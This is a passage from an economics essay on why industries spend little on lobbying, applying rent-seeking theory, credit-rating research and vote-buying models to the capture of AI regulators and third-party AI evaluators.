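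Damage here means a loss to the country's total welfare, which in the model includes industry profits. A barrier that only moves money from consumers to producers therefore does no damage. Suppose a barrier costs consumers $102 million and brings an industry $100 million. The damage is the $2 million difference, and the government would want at least $98 million to accept the barrier, nearly all of what the industry gains. If the damage were $3 million, the government would want $147 million, which is more than the industry gains, so the industry would not pay.

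At face value, this is strong evidence that little protection was for sale, but it fits poorly with what industries actually give. If the same weights applied to dairy support, the $1.3 million that producers gave in 2000 would compensate the government for less than $27,000 of damage, which is implausibly little for price supports worth almost $1 billion. Goldberg and Maggi could miss this mismatch because they used contributions only to identify which industries had organised lobbies. They estimated the weights from the pattern of protection, and the model makes no simple prediction about how much anyone pays.

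The test may also point to the sale of protection where there is none. Krishna simulated a simpler world in which organised industries get protection whenever imports surge, and the standard method still produced estimates consistent with the sale of protection.

*Heterogeneous Districts, Interests, and Trade Policy* (Gawande, Pinto and Pinto, 2025) offers another reason why trade barriers stayed low. It studies American trade barriers in 2002, just after China joined the World Trade Organization. In its model, legislators bargain on behalf of districts with different industries, and exporters oppose protection because they want access to foreign markets. Gawande, Pinto and Pinto estimate that exporters' interests carried as much weight as those of all the industries competing with imports. On this account, the industries competing with imports got little protection because they faced powerful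 opposition from exporters, and got more from 2017, after manufacturing exporters had weakened.

An AI overseer may seem hard to influence because opposing interests balance each other. If copyright holders or rival developers stopped resisting a change that the leading AI firms wanted, the same officials might grant it.

### What money does buy

The clearest evidence of an effect concerns access. In the summer of 2013, Kalla and Broockman worked with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted members of the House to sponsor a bill banning a chemical. The group emailed 191 congressional offices asking them to meet about a dozen of its local members, who had all given money to political campaigns. The emails to 64 offices, chosen at random, described these members as "local campaign donors", while the otherwise identical emails to the other 127 called them "local constituents".

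| Most senior person who met the group | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Member or any senior aide | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone from the office | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Random assignment rules out the possibility that the offices simply preferred people who already agreed with them. The counts are small, at eight of 64 offices (12.5 per cent) and three of 127 (2.4 per cent), but a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. Donors were at most slightly more likely to get a meeting of some kind, and their main advantage was that the person they met was more senior.

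It is unknown whether that changed any decision. Nine legislators sponsored the bill during the study, in the same proportion in both groups, and the House never voted on it. The experiment also can't be used to estimate what access costs, because the emails didn't include the size of the donations or who had received them.

Access of this kind may also depend on how much discretion officials have. For *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public records requests to municipalities in five American states and found no evidence that donors fared better. A legislator can choose whom to meet, but a city clerk is legally required to answer a records request no matter who sends it.

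Firms also pay for connections. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator brought in 24 per cent less revenue after the senator left office. Their knowledge of Congress had not changed, so the loss suggests that clients had been paying for the connection. The fall was immediate and lasting, and larger when the senator was more senior. Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) quotes an earlier version of the paper, which found a similar drop when a senator's departure was unexpected.

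The 24 per cent measures what clients were willing to pay, and clients can be wrong about what they are getting. It is also a poor guide to how much of a lobbyist's value comes from expertise, since the remaining 76 per cent may depend partly on other contacts. Still, more people are moving from Congress into lobbying. LegiStorm (2026), which tracks congressional staff, counted 866 members and aides who did so in 2025, 60 per cent more than in 2024 and the most on record. Such moves usually increase in the year after a presidential election, but the previous record was 777, in 2007.

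### How to tell for an AI overseer

Most of these findings apply only by analogy to AI overseers outside legislatures, though the evidence on access and connections probably applies best. Direct evidence would have to show whether an overseer would have decided differently without the developer's efforts to influence it.

Researchers will rarely be able to show this with ordinary statistics. In the example above, a campaign that raised the chance of success from 20 to 21 per cent doubled the firm's money. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that effect at the usual standard of significance, a researcher would need more than 25,000 cases with a campaign and as many without. An institute that issued 50 reports a year would take about a thousand years to produce that many. Influence could therefore be very profitable even if a study of a few dozen decisions found no effect.

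Detecting influence takes far fewer cases if each case is judged twice. A second team could assess an evaluator's test results without knowing which developer made the model or who paid for the work. If the evaluator's published conclusions were regularly milder than the second team's, and the gap was larger for clients that brought it more business, that would suggest clients were buying favourable conclusions. Similarly, a regulator's staff could record a provisional view before a developer contacts them. If the final decision matched that view, the developer's lobbying probably had no effect, even if the decision favoured the developer. If the decision differed, someone would still need to check whether the developer had made a good argument or only applied pressure.

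For a standards body, the most useful record would be a list of every change that firms proposed, including those the committee rejected, since a list of only the accepted changes would repeat the error in the tax holiday estimate. Independent experts could rate the proposals without knowing who had made them. If the committee accepted large developers' proposals more often than equally good ones from others, it would be favoring those developers, even if no money had changed hands.

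Staff departures could provide a test like the one with senators. If an official with close ties to a developer left a regulator for unrelated reasons, and the regulator promptly began treating the developer worse, the tie had probably helped the developer. New limits on gifts, secondments or later employment would allow another comparison. If decisions turned against industry after the limits took effect, that would suggest that firms had been influencing decisions, and doing so cheaply if they had been spending little. If spending fell and decisions stayed the same, there may have been little influence to buy, provided that firms had not moved their efforts to a channel the limits did not cover.

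## Competition among suppliers, and the market for AI evaluators

On the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen explains the Tullock paradox by competition among officials. An official who could hold out for $60 million may settle for $150,000 if somebody else can grant the same favour. Cowen thinks voters decide the largest programmes, such as Social Security, so he applies the argument only to the details of smaller policies. Several coalitions of legislators could usually pass such a measure, so each has to keep its price down. Cowen credits the idea to a paper by Roger Congleton and Robert Tollison, probably *The stability inducing propensities of very unstable coalitions* (1999).

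Suppose a measure needs three votes on a committee of five. Each member would sell a vote for as little as $150,000, and the firm would pay up to $60 million for all three. Three members ask for $10 million each. The other two would get nothing, so either would gain by offering a vote for $9 million. The member this displaces then has reason to offer $8 million, and the bidding continues until the price reaches $150,000, below which members would rather not sell. The firm then pays $450,000 for three votes, or 0.75 per cent of the most it would have paid.

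The price falls this far only if there are spare suppliers. If the five floors were $100,000, $150,000, $200,000, $300,000 and $400,000, the three cheapest members could each ask for almost $300,000, because replacing any one of them would cost the firm $300,000. If the other two would refuse any sum, the firm could not replace any of the three, and they could hold out for a share of the $60 million. Honest colleagues therefore raise the price that a dishonest official can ask. A second willing supplier can lower that price a lot, but a tenth lowers it little further.

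Legislatures also have gatekeepers. Most of the energy proposals in Kang's study never reached the floor of either chamber, and a committee chair who can block a bill may have no competitors. Cowen's argument therefore fits floor votes better than these earlier stages. Firms have to get past the gatekeepers and still spend little on lobbying, so competition is unlikely to fully explain the low spending.

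### Favours that several bodies must grant

Pricing works differently when a firm needs several approvals at once. The standard treatment is *Corruption*, by Shleifer and Vishny (1993), who contrast American passport offices with the agencies of post-Communist Russia. If a passport clerk asks an American for a bribe, the American can go to another clerk. A foreign investor in Russia had to satisfy several agencies, any of which could stop the project.

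To work out the difference in a simplified case, suppose the value of a permit varies across firms, spread evenly from zero to $12 million. The lowest price officials will accept is near zero, and they charge every firm the same price because they cannot tell the firms apart.

| Whose approval a firm needs | Total price | Share of firms that pay |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two rival bodies | Close to zero | Nearly all |
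| One body | $6 million | One half |
| Two bodies that set their prices separately | $8 million | One third |
| Three bodies that set their prices separately | $9 million | One quarter |

A single body that raises its price loses all the income from the firms it drives away. When two bodies each hold a veto, part of that loss falls on the other, so each charges more than would maximize their combined income. Together they charge more than a single body would but collect less, about $267 million from every 100 firms compared with $300 million.

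An added stage of approval raises the price of a new favour but lowers the price of preventing a new rule. If three bodies must approve a new restriction on AI developers, any of them can block it, so a firm that wants to stop it can treat them as rival suppliers of a refusal. In European standards, a developer that wants a lax test to count as compliance needs both the standards committee and the Commission to agree, but if it only wants delay, it needs just one of them to hesitate.

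### Evaluators as rival suppliers

Private evaluators come closer to Cowen's conditions than any legislature does. Where no law assigns an evaluator, a developer can choose its own and switch to another next time if it dislikes the result. The favour it might want is a milder conclusion or a report that omits an awkward finding.

A developer can gain influence over its evaluators without bribery. If it renews the contracts of evaluators it finds reasonable, its business will shift over several years towards the lenient ones, even if no evaluator ever alters a report to please a client. The developer pays only the ordinary fee for this influence, and might even save money if lenient evaluators do less work.

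Competition could also make evaluators stricter. A developer may want a strict report because customers, insurers or governments will believe it, and a report from an evaluator known to be lenient would be useless to that developer. The net effect depends on whether readers can tell a strict report from a lenient one. Researchers have studied that question most closely in the market for credit ratings.

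### Credit ratings after Fitch

A credit rating is a published opinion on how likely a borrower is to default. The borrower pays for it and investors read it for free, which gives the rating agency a reason to please the borrower. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), long dominated the American market. A competitor, Fitch, then increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

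Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used differences in Fitch's growth across industries to study how the two older agencies responded. Where Fitch gained share, their ratings rose and became less informative about bond yields. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, firms in S&P's riskier "speculative" grades were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms in its safer grades when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

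Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where default was already hard to predict. But ordinary accounting ratios predicted default just as well in those industries, so the firms themselves had probably not become harder to judge. Becker and Milbourn also found that Fitch's share did not follow the growth of borrowing or profits in an industry. They got similar results when they replaced Fitch's actual share with a forecast based only on its position in 1995. (An industry could hardly have arranged its 1995 market to suit ratings ten years later.)

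One of their preferred explanations is reputation. An agency that inflates a rating risks losing future business if investors find out, and competition leaves it with less future business to lose. Suppose an AI evaluator's future profits are worth $20 million, and a softened report has a 5 per cent chance of coming to light and destroying the business. The expected loss is $1 million, so the evaluator would not soften a report to win an extra contract worth $800,000. If new rivals cut its future profits to $10 million, the expected loss falls to $500,000 and the same contract becomes worth taking.

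Other researchers disagree about the facts. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings. Their main result concerns the level of ratings, so it is weaker evidence against the finding about default. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers 2000 to 2016 and finds that S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained share but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. DBRS seems to have used lenient ratings to enter the market, and closer regulation weakened the tendency to inflate ratings. The evidence suggests that adding competitors does not reliably improve ratings when the rated party pays, and may make them worse.

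### Why two raters can be worse than one

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models how this could happen. An agency posts its fee, studies the investment and shows the issuer a proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors understand the conflict of interest, while others trust whatever rating they see. The agency loses reputation if an investment it rated highly defaults, and it inflates the rating when the fee exceeds the expected value of that loss.

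A second rating agency may give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance at a good rating. Bolton and colleagues find that the second effect often outweighs the first, making a monopoly more efficient than a duopoly under a wide range of conditions. In a two-period version of their model, where reputation depends on future profits, the monopoly is always more efficient. Ratings inflation is worse in booms, when more investors are trusting and defaults are rarer, and when one client accounts for a large part of an agency's business.

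Shopping for ratings distorts the published results even if every rater is honest. Suppose a model is unsafe, and careful evaluators each have a 20 per cent chance of wrongly passing it, with independent errors. A developer that consults two of them and publishes only the better result has a 36 per cent chance of a pass. With five evaluators the chance is 67 per cent. Skreta and Veldkamp, in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, note that shopping helps the seller only when ratings differ, which happens more often with complicated products. Evaluators' results for the same AI model can differ a great deal, since a result may depend on which tools they give the model and how hard they try to bring out what it can do.

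Mistakes in AI evaluation are at least as slow to appear as mistakes in credit ratings. A bond either defaults or pays, but a model with a dangerous capability may cause no harm for years. Readers also have to take much of a report on trust when they can't repeat its tests on an unreleased model. Clients are even more concentrated. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that 12 firms accounted for 80 per cent of the business in a sample of subprime mortgage deals, and there are fewer than 12 leading AI developers. An evaluator with six clients that paid equal fees would lose a sixth of its income if one left.

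The payment terms are less alike. In Bolton and colleagues' model, an issuer can see the rating before deciding whether to pay, whereas a developer that pays in advance, or pays nothing, cannot make the fee depend on the result. They find that advance payment removes the reason to inflate a rating but does not stop shopping. To end shopping, issuers would also have to disclose every rating they commission. Advance payment also gives an agency less reason to work carefully, because it has already received its fee.

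Who pays for ratings may matter more than how many raters there are. In Wang and Xu's (2015) model, competition makes ratings worse when issuers pay for publication. If agencies can also publish ratings that nobody ordered, competition reduces rating inflation, and if a third party pays, every agency reports truthfully. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat gives some support to the third-party result.

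### Fees, access and the right to publish

AI evaluators have several kinds of income. Developers used to test their models almost entirely with their own staff, but *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes how they have begun to bring in non-profit groups such as METR and Apollo Research. Developers also hire consultants. In 2023 Anthropic hired Gryphon Scientific, which Deloitte later bought, to examine whether its models could speed up work on biological weapons.

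METR relies mainly on donations. Its stated policy in 2025 was to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepted free model access and computing credits. Under that policy, the fee in Bolton and colleagues' model is zero, so a developer can't reward a mild report by paying more. But METR needs a developer's approval to test an unreleased model, and a developer that disliked its reports could withhold permission.

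Developers can also attach conditions to access. When METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the text. METR said the other reports on its website were not subject to this condition, which it attributed to the sensitive information OpenAI had shared. METR therefore got deeper access but had less freedom to publish. Readers could take the condition into account because METR disclosed it, but they could not tell whether OpenAI's staff had asked for changes.

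Donations can also create a conflict of interest. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, much of which is in Anthropic shares, and many people at the company care about AI safety. An evaluator that relied on such gifts would receive no fee from Anthropic, but its income would still rise and fall with Anthropic's share price. Donors may also prefer groups with views of the risks similar to their own. Pooled funding would weaken the link between any one donor and any one report.

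### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had a related problem with FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics questions it released in November 2024. At the time, the best models solved about 2 per cent of them. In December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25 per cent. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

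In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and had access to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but only verbally. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors.

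Nobody showed that OpenAI had trained on the problems, and Epoch's lead mathematician said he believed the score was genuine, but it was harder for anyone else to check. In response, Epoch prepared a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. In April 2025 it tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public and reported a score of about 10 per cent. Epoch gave innocent reasons for the gap, saying that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a better set-up and that the two tests covered different selections of problems.

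The episode weakens the idea that a developer's money buys a favourable result, since Epoch published a number well below its funder's. It is better evidence about disclosure, because OpenAI obtained a period of silence and privileged access to the test through an ordinary commercial contract, and Epoch apparently did not realise how much those terms would harm it until other people objected. Epoch could run the later test without special access because OpenAI had released the model.

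### The White House accord

Outside audits of the leading American developers became a formal commitment on 29 September 2026. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump, who had adopted "super intelligence" as his term for AI. The firms agreed to four layers of control over their most advanced models:

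- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the firm fixes what they find

The accord created no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the firms' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only a start.

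The White House later set part of the timetable. After officials from the administration's AI task force met the signatories, The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that the firms had a deadline for hiring outside auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the deadline as 31 December 2026, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Each developer will choose and hire its own auditor, and will pay for the work unless somebody else offers to.

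That arrangement caused trouble in credit ratings, and some auditors have said so. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary for Federal News Network, another auditor argues that a credible market has to protect people who do the work properly from competitors who don't. This is Cowen's undercutting, but on quality instead of price, because the careful auditor loses the contract to one who checks less. Both writers have an interest in the answer, since Desai's firm sells accredited assessments of this kind and rules about who may audit would keep some competitors out. However, the ratings research gives independent grounds for their argument.

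Two features of the accord may limit the damage. First, the auditor reports to a committee of the board as well as to the managers whose controls it checks, and directors who fear lawsuits may want to hear bad news early. Second, all six firms made their commitment in public, so a firm that changed auditors after a critical report would attract attention if outsiders knew about the report. But an auditor whose findings stay inside the company has little public reputation to protect.

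### METR's review of Anthropic

The strongest recent evidence against the gloomy view is a review that METR published on 20 October 2026. It assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It judged the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

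METR depended on Anthropic's goodwill for access to confidential material, and it used that access to publish an unwelcome assessment. An evaluator competing simply to please developers would not have done this. METR's finances may help to explain why it did. It does not rely on developers' fees, and its donors support it because they expect independent judgement. A lenient report would put that support at risk, so METR's reputation matters more to it than any one developer's approval.

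Still, a reputation protected by donors is different from one protected by clients. S&P also claimed, in a June 2007 statement cited by Becker and Milbourn, that "reputation is more important than revenues". Shortly afterwards, many securities to which the rating agencies had given top ratings collapsed. A commercial AI auditor under the accord will be closer to S&P's position than to METR's.

One critical review also doesn't show how developers treat evaluators over time. Anthropic may have invited scrutiny because it expected to come out fairly well, while a developer with more to hide would not have asked. METR agreed with the main conclusion, so its candour did Anthropic little harm. A better test would be whether developers give as much access to evaluators that have criticised them as to those that have not. A record of access requests and refusals would let outsiders check this.

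### Licensed private regulators

Some reformers want to keep competition among private overseers but make each answer to the government. Hadfield and Clark propose "regulatory markets", in which a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. Every AI developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator but may choose which one and switch later. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be among the regulated firms.

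One of Hadfield and Clark's examples concerns biological weapons. A government would set a date by which developers must have contracts with a licensed testing company. A group of experts would grant licences to companies whose tests justified high confidence that a model could not help terrorists make dangerous toxins. The experts would keep reviewing the companies' performance and tighten the criteria as knowledge improved. Hadfield and Clark think the fees would draw investment and talent into testing methods that governments could not develop themselves.

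Hadfield and Clark argue that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency rather than by being lenient, because a regulator that missed the government's targets would lose its licence. They also expect competitors to expose one another's cheating, and argue that a government could more easily watch five or ten regulators than 1,000 AI companies. They accept that regulators might help their clients cheat, and cite the credit rating agencies and Boeing as warnings. The agencies had legal protection from liability for their errors and no formal government oversight. Boeing was certifying its own aircraft, and the underfunded Federal Aviation Administration did too little to oversee it.

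The reply is convincing where outcomes are frequent and easy to count. A government could compare accident rates among self-driving cars under different regulators and soon find the lax one. This comparison is much harder for catastrophes because they are rare. Suppose a strict regulator's clients together have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing one each year, and a lax regulator's clients have a 1 per cent chance. Over ten years, even the lax regulator would have about a 90 per cent chance of a clean record. The licensing experts in the weapons example would therefore have to judge the quality of tests in advance, which is the technical work the proposal was meant to move out of government.

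A market of regulators also simplifies oversight less at the frontier. Watching ten regulators is easier than watching 1,000 firms, but only six firms signed the accord, and a government could watch them directly. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three developers would be too few to support a competitive market of regulators.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) builds on their idea but makes participation voluntary. A developer that passes a licensed body's yearly audit is protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models, unless the developer behaves recklessly or deceitfully. Ball wants several licensed bodies so that competition will hold down the complexity and cost of compliance, but that competition could also make the bodies lenient.

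To prevent a race to the bottom, Ball proposes that if the government revokes a certifying body's licence because of one developer's failure, every developer that body certified would lose protection. Developers would then have reason to avoid bodies that accept careless clients.

Whether the threat of revocation works depends on how likely the government is to carry it out. If the protection is worth $500 million to a developer and a lax body saves it $10 million a year, the developer should avoid that body only if it expects at least a 2 per cent chance of revocation each year. Ball calls the penalty a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct. Revoking a lax body's licence would also be more disruptive the more developers it had certified. A body that had certified most of the industry could be the safest one to choose, because no government would want to expose all the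 leading developers to lawsuits at once. Hadfield and Clark suggest capping each body's market share to preserve competition, and a cap would also make the threat more credible.

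## Small individual stakes among firms, officials and the public

Small individual stakes can lower the price of a favour even when one official decides alone, whereas competition lowers it only when somebody else could grant the favour. A favour worth $10 billion to an industry may be worth much less to each firm that could pay for it, and very little to the official who grants it or to any one person who bears its cost.

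A lighter rule helps every firm in an industry, including those that did not lobby for it, so each has reason to free ride by leaving the lobbying to the others. The people whom the rule would harm have the same reason to leave the resistance to one another. The economist Mancur Olson made the basic argument in 1965. He expected small groups to organise more easily, because each member gets a larger share of what its own effort achieves. Hillman and Ursprung report that Tullock came to agree. He wrote in 1993 that free riding "undoubtedly reduces the total amount of rent-seeking activity".

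### Contests between groups

In 1990 Heinrich Ursprung added free riding to Tullock's contest. Two groups compete, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent. Every member decides separately how much to give, and stops when another dollar would raise their own expected benefit by less than a dollar. Nobody counts the benefit to the rest of the group. Total spending is then

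v₁v₂ / (v₁ + v₂)

This has the same form as the formula for two individuals with unequal stakes, but v₁ and v₂ are now the stakes of one member of each group. The number of members in each group has no effect.

Suppose a lighter rule would bring five AI developers $2 billion each and cost 50 million people $10 each. The formula gives total spending of about $10. The firms account for nearly all of it and are almost certain to win, although the public together has $500 million at stake. If each side acted as one, total spending would be $476 million and the public would win about 5 per cent of the time.

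How a loss is divided can therefore matter more than its size. If the same $500 million loss fell on 500 people, at $1 million each, predicted spending would rise from $10 to almost $1 million.

In the case of sugar, American consumers were losing $1.1 billion a year, or about $4.40 per person. The model would therefore predict total spending of less than $5 a year, far below the industry's $192,000. Either some opponent of the industry had much more than $5 at stake, as a large food manufacturer would, or the industry was paying for something other than defeating its opponents.

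### Donors, advocacy groups and other omissions

The largest omission is people who care about a decision for reasons other than their own money. In Ursprung's model, only the members of a group with the highest stake contribute, so one donor can change the result. If a donor who valued stricter oversight at $50 million joined the 50 million people in the example, total spending would be $48.8 million instead of $10. The public's chance of winning would still be only 2.4 per cent, but the firms would have to spend almost $48 million to keep it that low.

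Advocacy organisations can have a similar effect by pooling small gifts from supporters who do not expect a financial return. Counter-spending by AI safety groups may therefore raise the cost of influence by far more than the public's individual losses would suggest. People can also resist by voting, which takes little effort and is not included in the model.

According to Hillman and Ursprung, the result that only the highest-stake members contribute also depends on each unit of effort being as hard as the one before. If effort becomes harder as people do more of it, everyone may contribute a little, and a large group may then spend more than a small one. They conclude that contest theory alone does not establish Olson's view of large groups, which needs evidence.

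Free riding also depends on how the winners divide the prize. Suppose two industries of five firms each compete for a $1 billion subsidy. If the winning firms share it equally, each has $200 million at stake and total spending is $100 million. If they share it in proportion to what each spent on lobbying, a firm that doesn't lobby receives nothing. The ten firms then behave like ten separate contestants and spend $900 million in total. A lighter safety rule is more like the equal split, because it applies to every developer regardless of who lobbied. Government contracts are easier to reserve for particular firms.

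### Free riding among a few large developers

A few large AI developers should free-ride less than an industry of many small firms. If 1,000 firms each stood to gain $10 million from a lighter rule and their opponent had $50 million at stake, the model predicts total spending of $8.3 million and a 17 per cent chance of the industry winning. If the same total gain of $10 billion were split among five firms, total spending would be $48.8 million and the industry's chance of winning would be 98 per cent.

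The table compares five firms that decide separately with five that act as one. Each firm has $2 billion at stake.

| Opponent | Total spending, firms separate | Firms' chance of winning | Total spending, firms as one | Firms' chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million people with $10 each | $10 | Almost 100% | $10 | Almost 100% |
| One group with $50 million at stake | $48.8 million | 97.6% | $49.8 million | 99.5% |
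| The whole public acting as one, with $500 million at stake | $400 million | 80% | $476 million | 95.2% |
| One rival developer with $2 billion at stake | $1 billion | 50% | $1.67 billion | 83.3% |

Free riding hardly affects the developers when the opposition is weak, since any one of them has enough at stake to pay for the whole campaign, but it starts to hurt them when the opposition is strong. On these figures, five separate firms would spend about $48 million (roughly 0.5 per cent of their combined stake) against the $50 million group and $320 million (roughly 3 per cent) against a united public. If AI developers spend much less than that on a decision of this size, free riding explains little of the gap, and the more likely reasons are weak opposition or a low return on money.

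One firm may also pay for the rest. If a single developer had $4 billion at stake and the other four had $1.5 billion each, only the largest would spend anything in the model. Some recent political giving fits this pattern. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that some of the biggest individual gifts to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political action committee, came from people who run or invest in AI companies. One OpenAI executive and his wife gave the committee $25 million in 2025. Free riding would not lead us to expect such a gift, because any lighter regulation that followed would help OpenAI's competitors too. But the couple may have given out of conviction, or in the hope of a benefit for OpenAI alone.

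### Officials' pay and prospects

An official's floor price does not depend on what the favour is worth to the firm. In the earlier illustration, raising the firm's stake from $1 billion to $10 billion would raise the ceiling from $60 million to $600 million. The floor would stay at $150,000 because the official would still be risking the same salary, pension and reputation.

AI developers pay much more than the governments that test their models. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, and the main American civil service pay scale was capped at $195,200. Anthropic and OpenAI advertised many research jobs that year at more than $300,000, plus shares.

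The gap between public and private pay makes a developer's job offer more tempting, but it also gives an official more to lose if a scandal would make developers unwilling to hire them. Low public pay also affects who applies. Someone who turned down $300,000 to test models for a government may care a great deal about the work and be very hard to sway. Others may see the post as a step towards a job with a developer.

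For example, an official who could earn $220,000 a year more at a developer, and would stay there for five years, would gain $1.1 million from the job. If leniency raised the chance of an offer from 20 to 30 per cent, it would be worth an expected $110,000 to the official. The developer would pay nothing extra if it had to fill the post anyway. If it preferred to hire tough examiners, strictness would raise the official's expected earnings instead.

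The first director of the American AI Safety Institute joined Anthropic in 2025, and the British institute recruited its chief scientist from Google DeepMind. Staff at these institutes can therefore reasonably expect that they may later work for a developer. Such moves are a normal way for a new field to share scarce expertise, and neither of these two is evidence that anyone made a biased decision.

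De Chiara and Schwarz argue that the expectation of a later industry job can influence officials without any explicit agreement. If an industry regularly hires lenient regulators, leniency becomes a norm that everyone understands, with no promise for a prosecutor to use as evidence. American law bars senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year after they leave, but a developer can still hire them for other work.

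Research on other agencies has found both leniency and strictness. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. But *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission and found that those who later joined law firms defending the commission's targets had generally been tougher in office. It found some evidence of the opposite among lawyers based in Washington.

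The difference may come from what the next employer wants. A law firm that defends clients against the commission wants lawyers who can build a strong case, and the commission's lawyers can show that by winning. A patent applicant, by contrast, gains directly from a lenient examiner. By this reasoning, technical testers at an AI institute have some incentive to be strict, because finding a dangerous flaw shows a skill that developers need. Staff who negotiate access or draft rules may have more to gain from being agreeable.

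Even strict officials can leave some firms with more influence than others. Brezis and Cariolle studied the 20 largest American diversified banks and found that regulators with more "bureaucratic capital" (roughly, what they had built up in office that was valuable to a bank) were more likely to join the top five banks. In AI, the developers that can pay most may likewise end up with the people who know the overseers best.

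### Dal Bó's committee result

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2007) shows that an outsider can sway a committee for almost nothing if they can reward decisive votes differently from the rest, even though a committee might seem more expensive to sway than one official. Dal Bó's 2004 version uses a committee of three, but the result holds for a committee of any size and any majority short of unanimity.

In a hypothetical committee of five that decides by majority, each member would suffer harm worth $1 million if a firm's proposal passed. The firm promises every member $1 for a yes vote, plus $1 million if that vote is decisive. A yes vote is decisive when exactly two of the other four members also vote yes.

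| Other members voting yes | Effect of this member's vote | Gain from voting yes instead of no |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | None, the proposal fails | $1 |
| 2 | Decides the result | $1, after $1,000,001 in payment and $1 million in harm |
| 3 or 4 | None, the proposal passes | $1 |

Every member does better by voting yes, whatever the others do. All five therefore vote yes, and no single member's vote is decisive. The firm pays $5 for a decision that costs the members a combined $5 million. A single official with the same dislike of the proposal would have wanted $1 million to approve it. Talking it over wouldn't help the members, because each would still gain by breaking an informal agreement to vote no.

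Dal Bó offers this as one explanation of the Tullock paradox, but it depends on strong assumptions. There must be only one outsider, who can see how everyone voted and make payments depend on it. The members must believe the outsider would pay $1 million for a decisive vote, although no court would enforce the promise. They must care about the result but not about how they voted, and be unable to make binding agreements with one another. Changing these assumptions can raise the price sharply.

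| Change to the example | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|
| None | $5 |
| Voting yes costs each member $200,000 in reputation or conscience, whatever the result | $1 million |
| The firm can reward only a yes vote or the overall result, not a decisive vote | $3 million |
| Two of the five members refuse any payment | $3 million |
| The decision must be unanimous | $5 million |

If one member refuses, the firm's cost does not rise, because the four willing members can still pass the proposal with a vote to spare. If a second refuses, each of the other three votes becomes decisive, and the firm has to pay $1 million for each. A third refusal blocks the proposal. Competition between outsiders would also end nearly free capture, but Dal Bó notes that it can survive if entry costs a rival even a small amount.

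Buying votes also costs more when the buyer is unsure of the members' preferences. In *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, Louis-Sidois and Musolff assume that only the members know how much they dislike the proposal. An outsider who wants to be sure of winning then has to pay at least 50 per cent more members than the number of votes needed. To be sure of three votes on a committee of five, the outsider would have to pay all five members. If the committee and the required majority grow in proportion, the cost rises more slowly than the committee's size.

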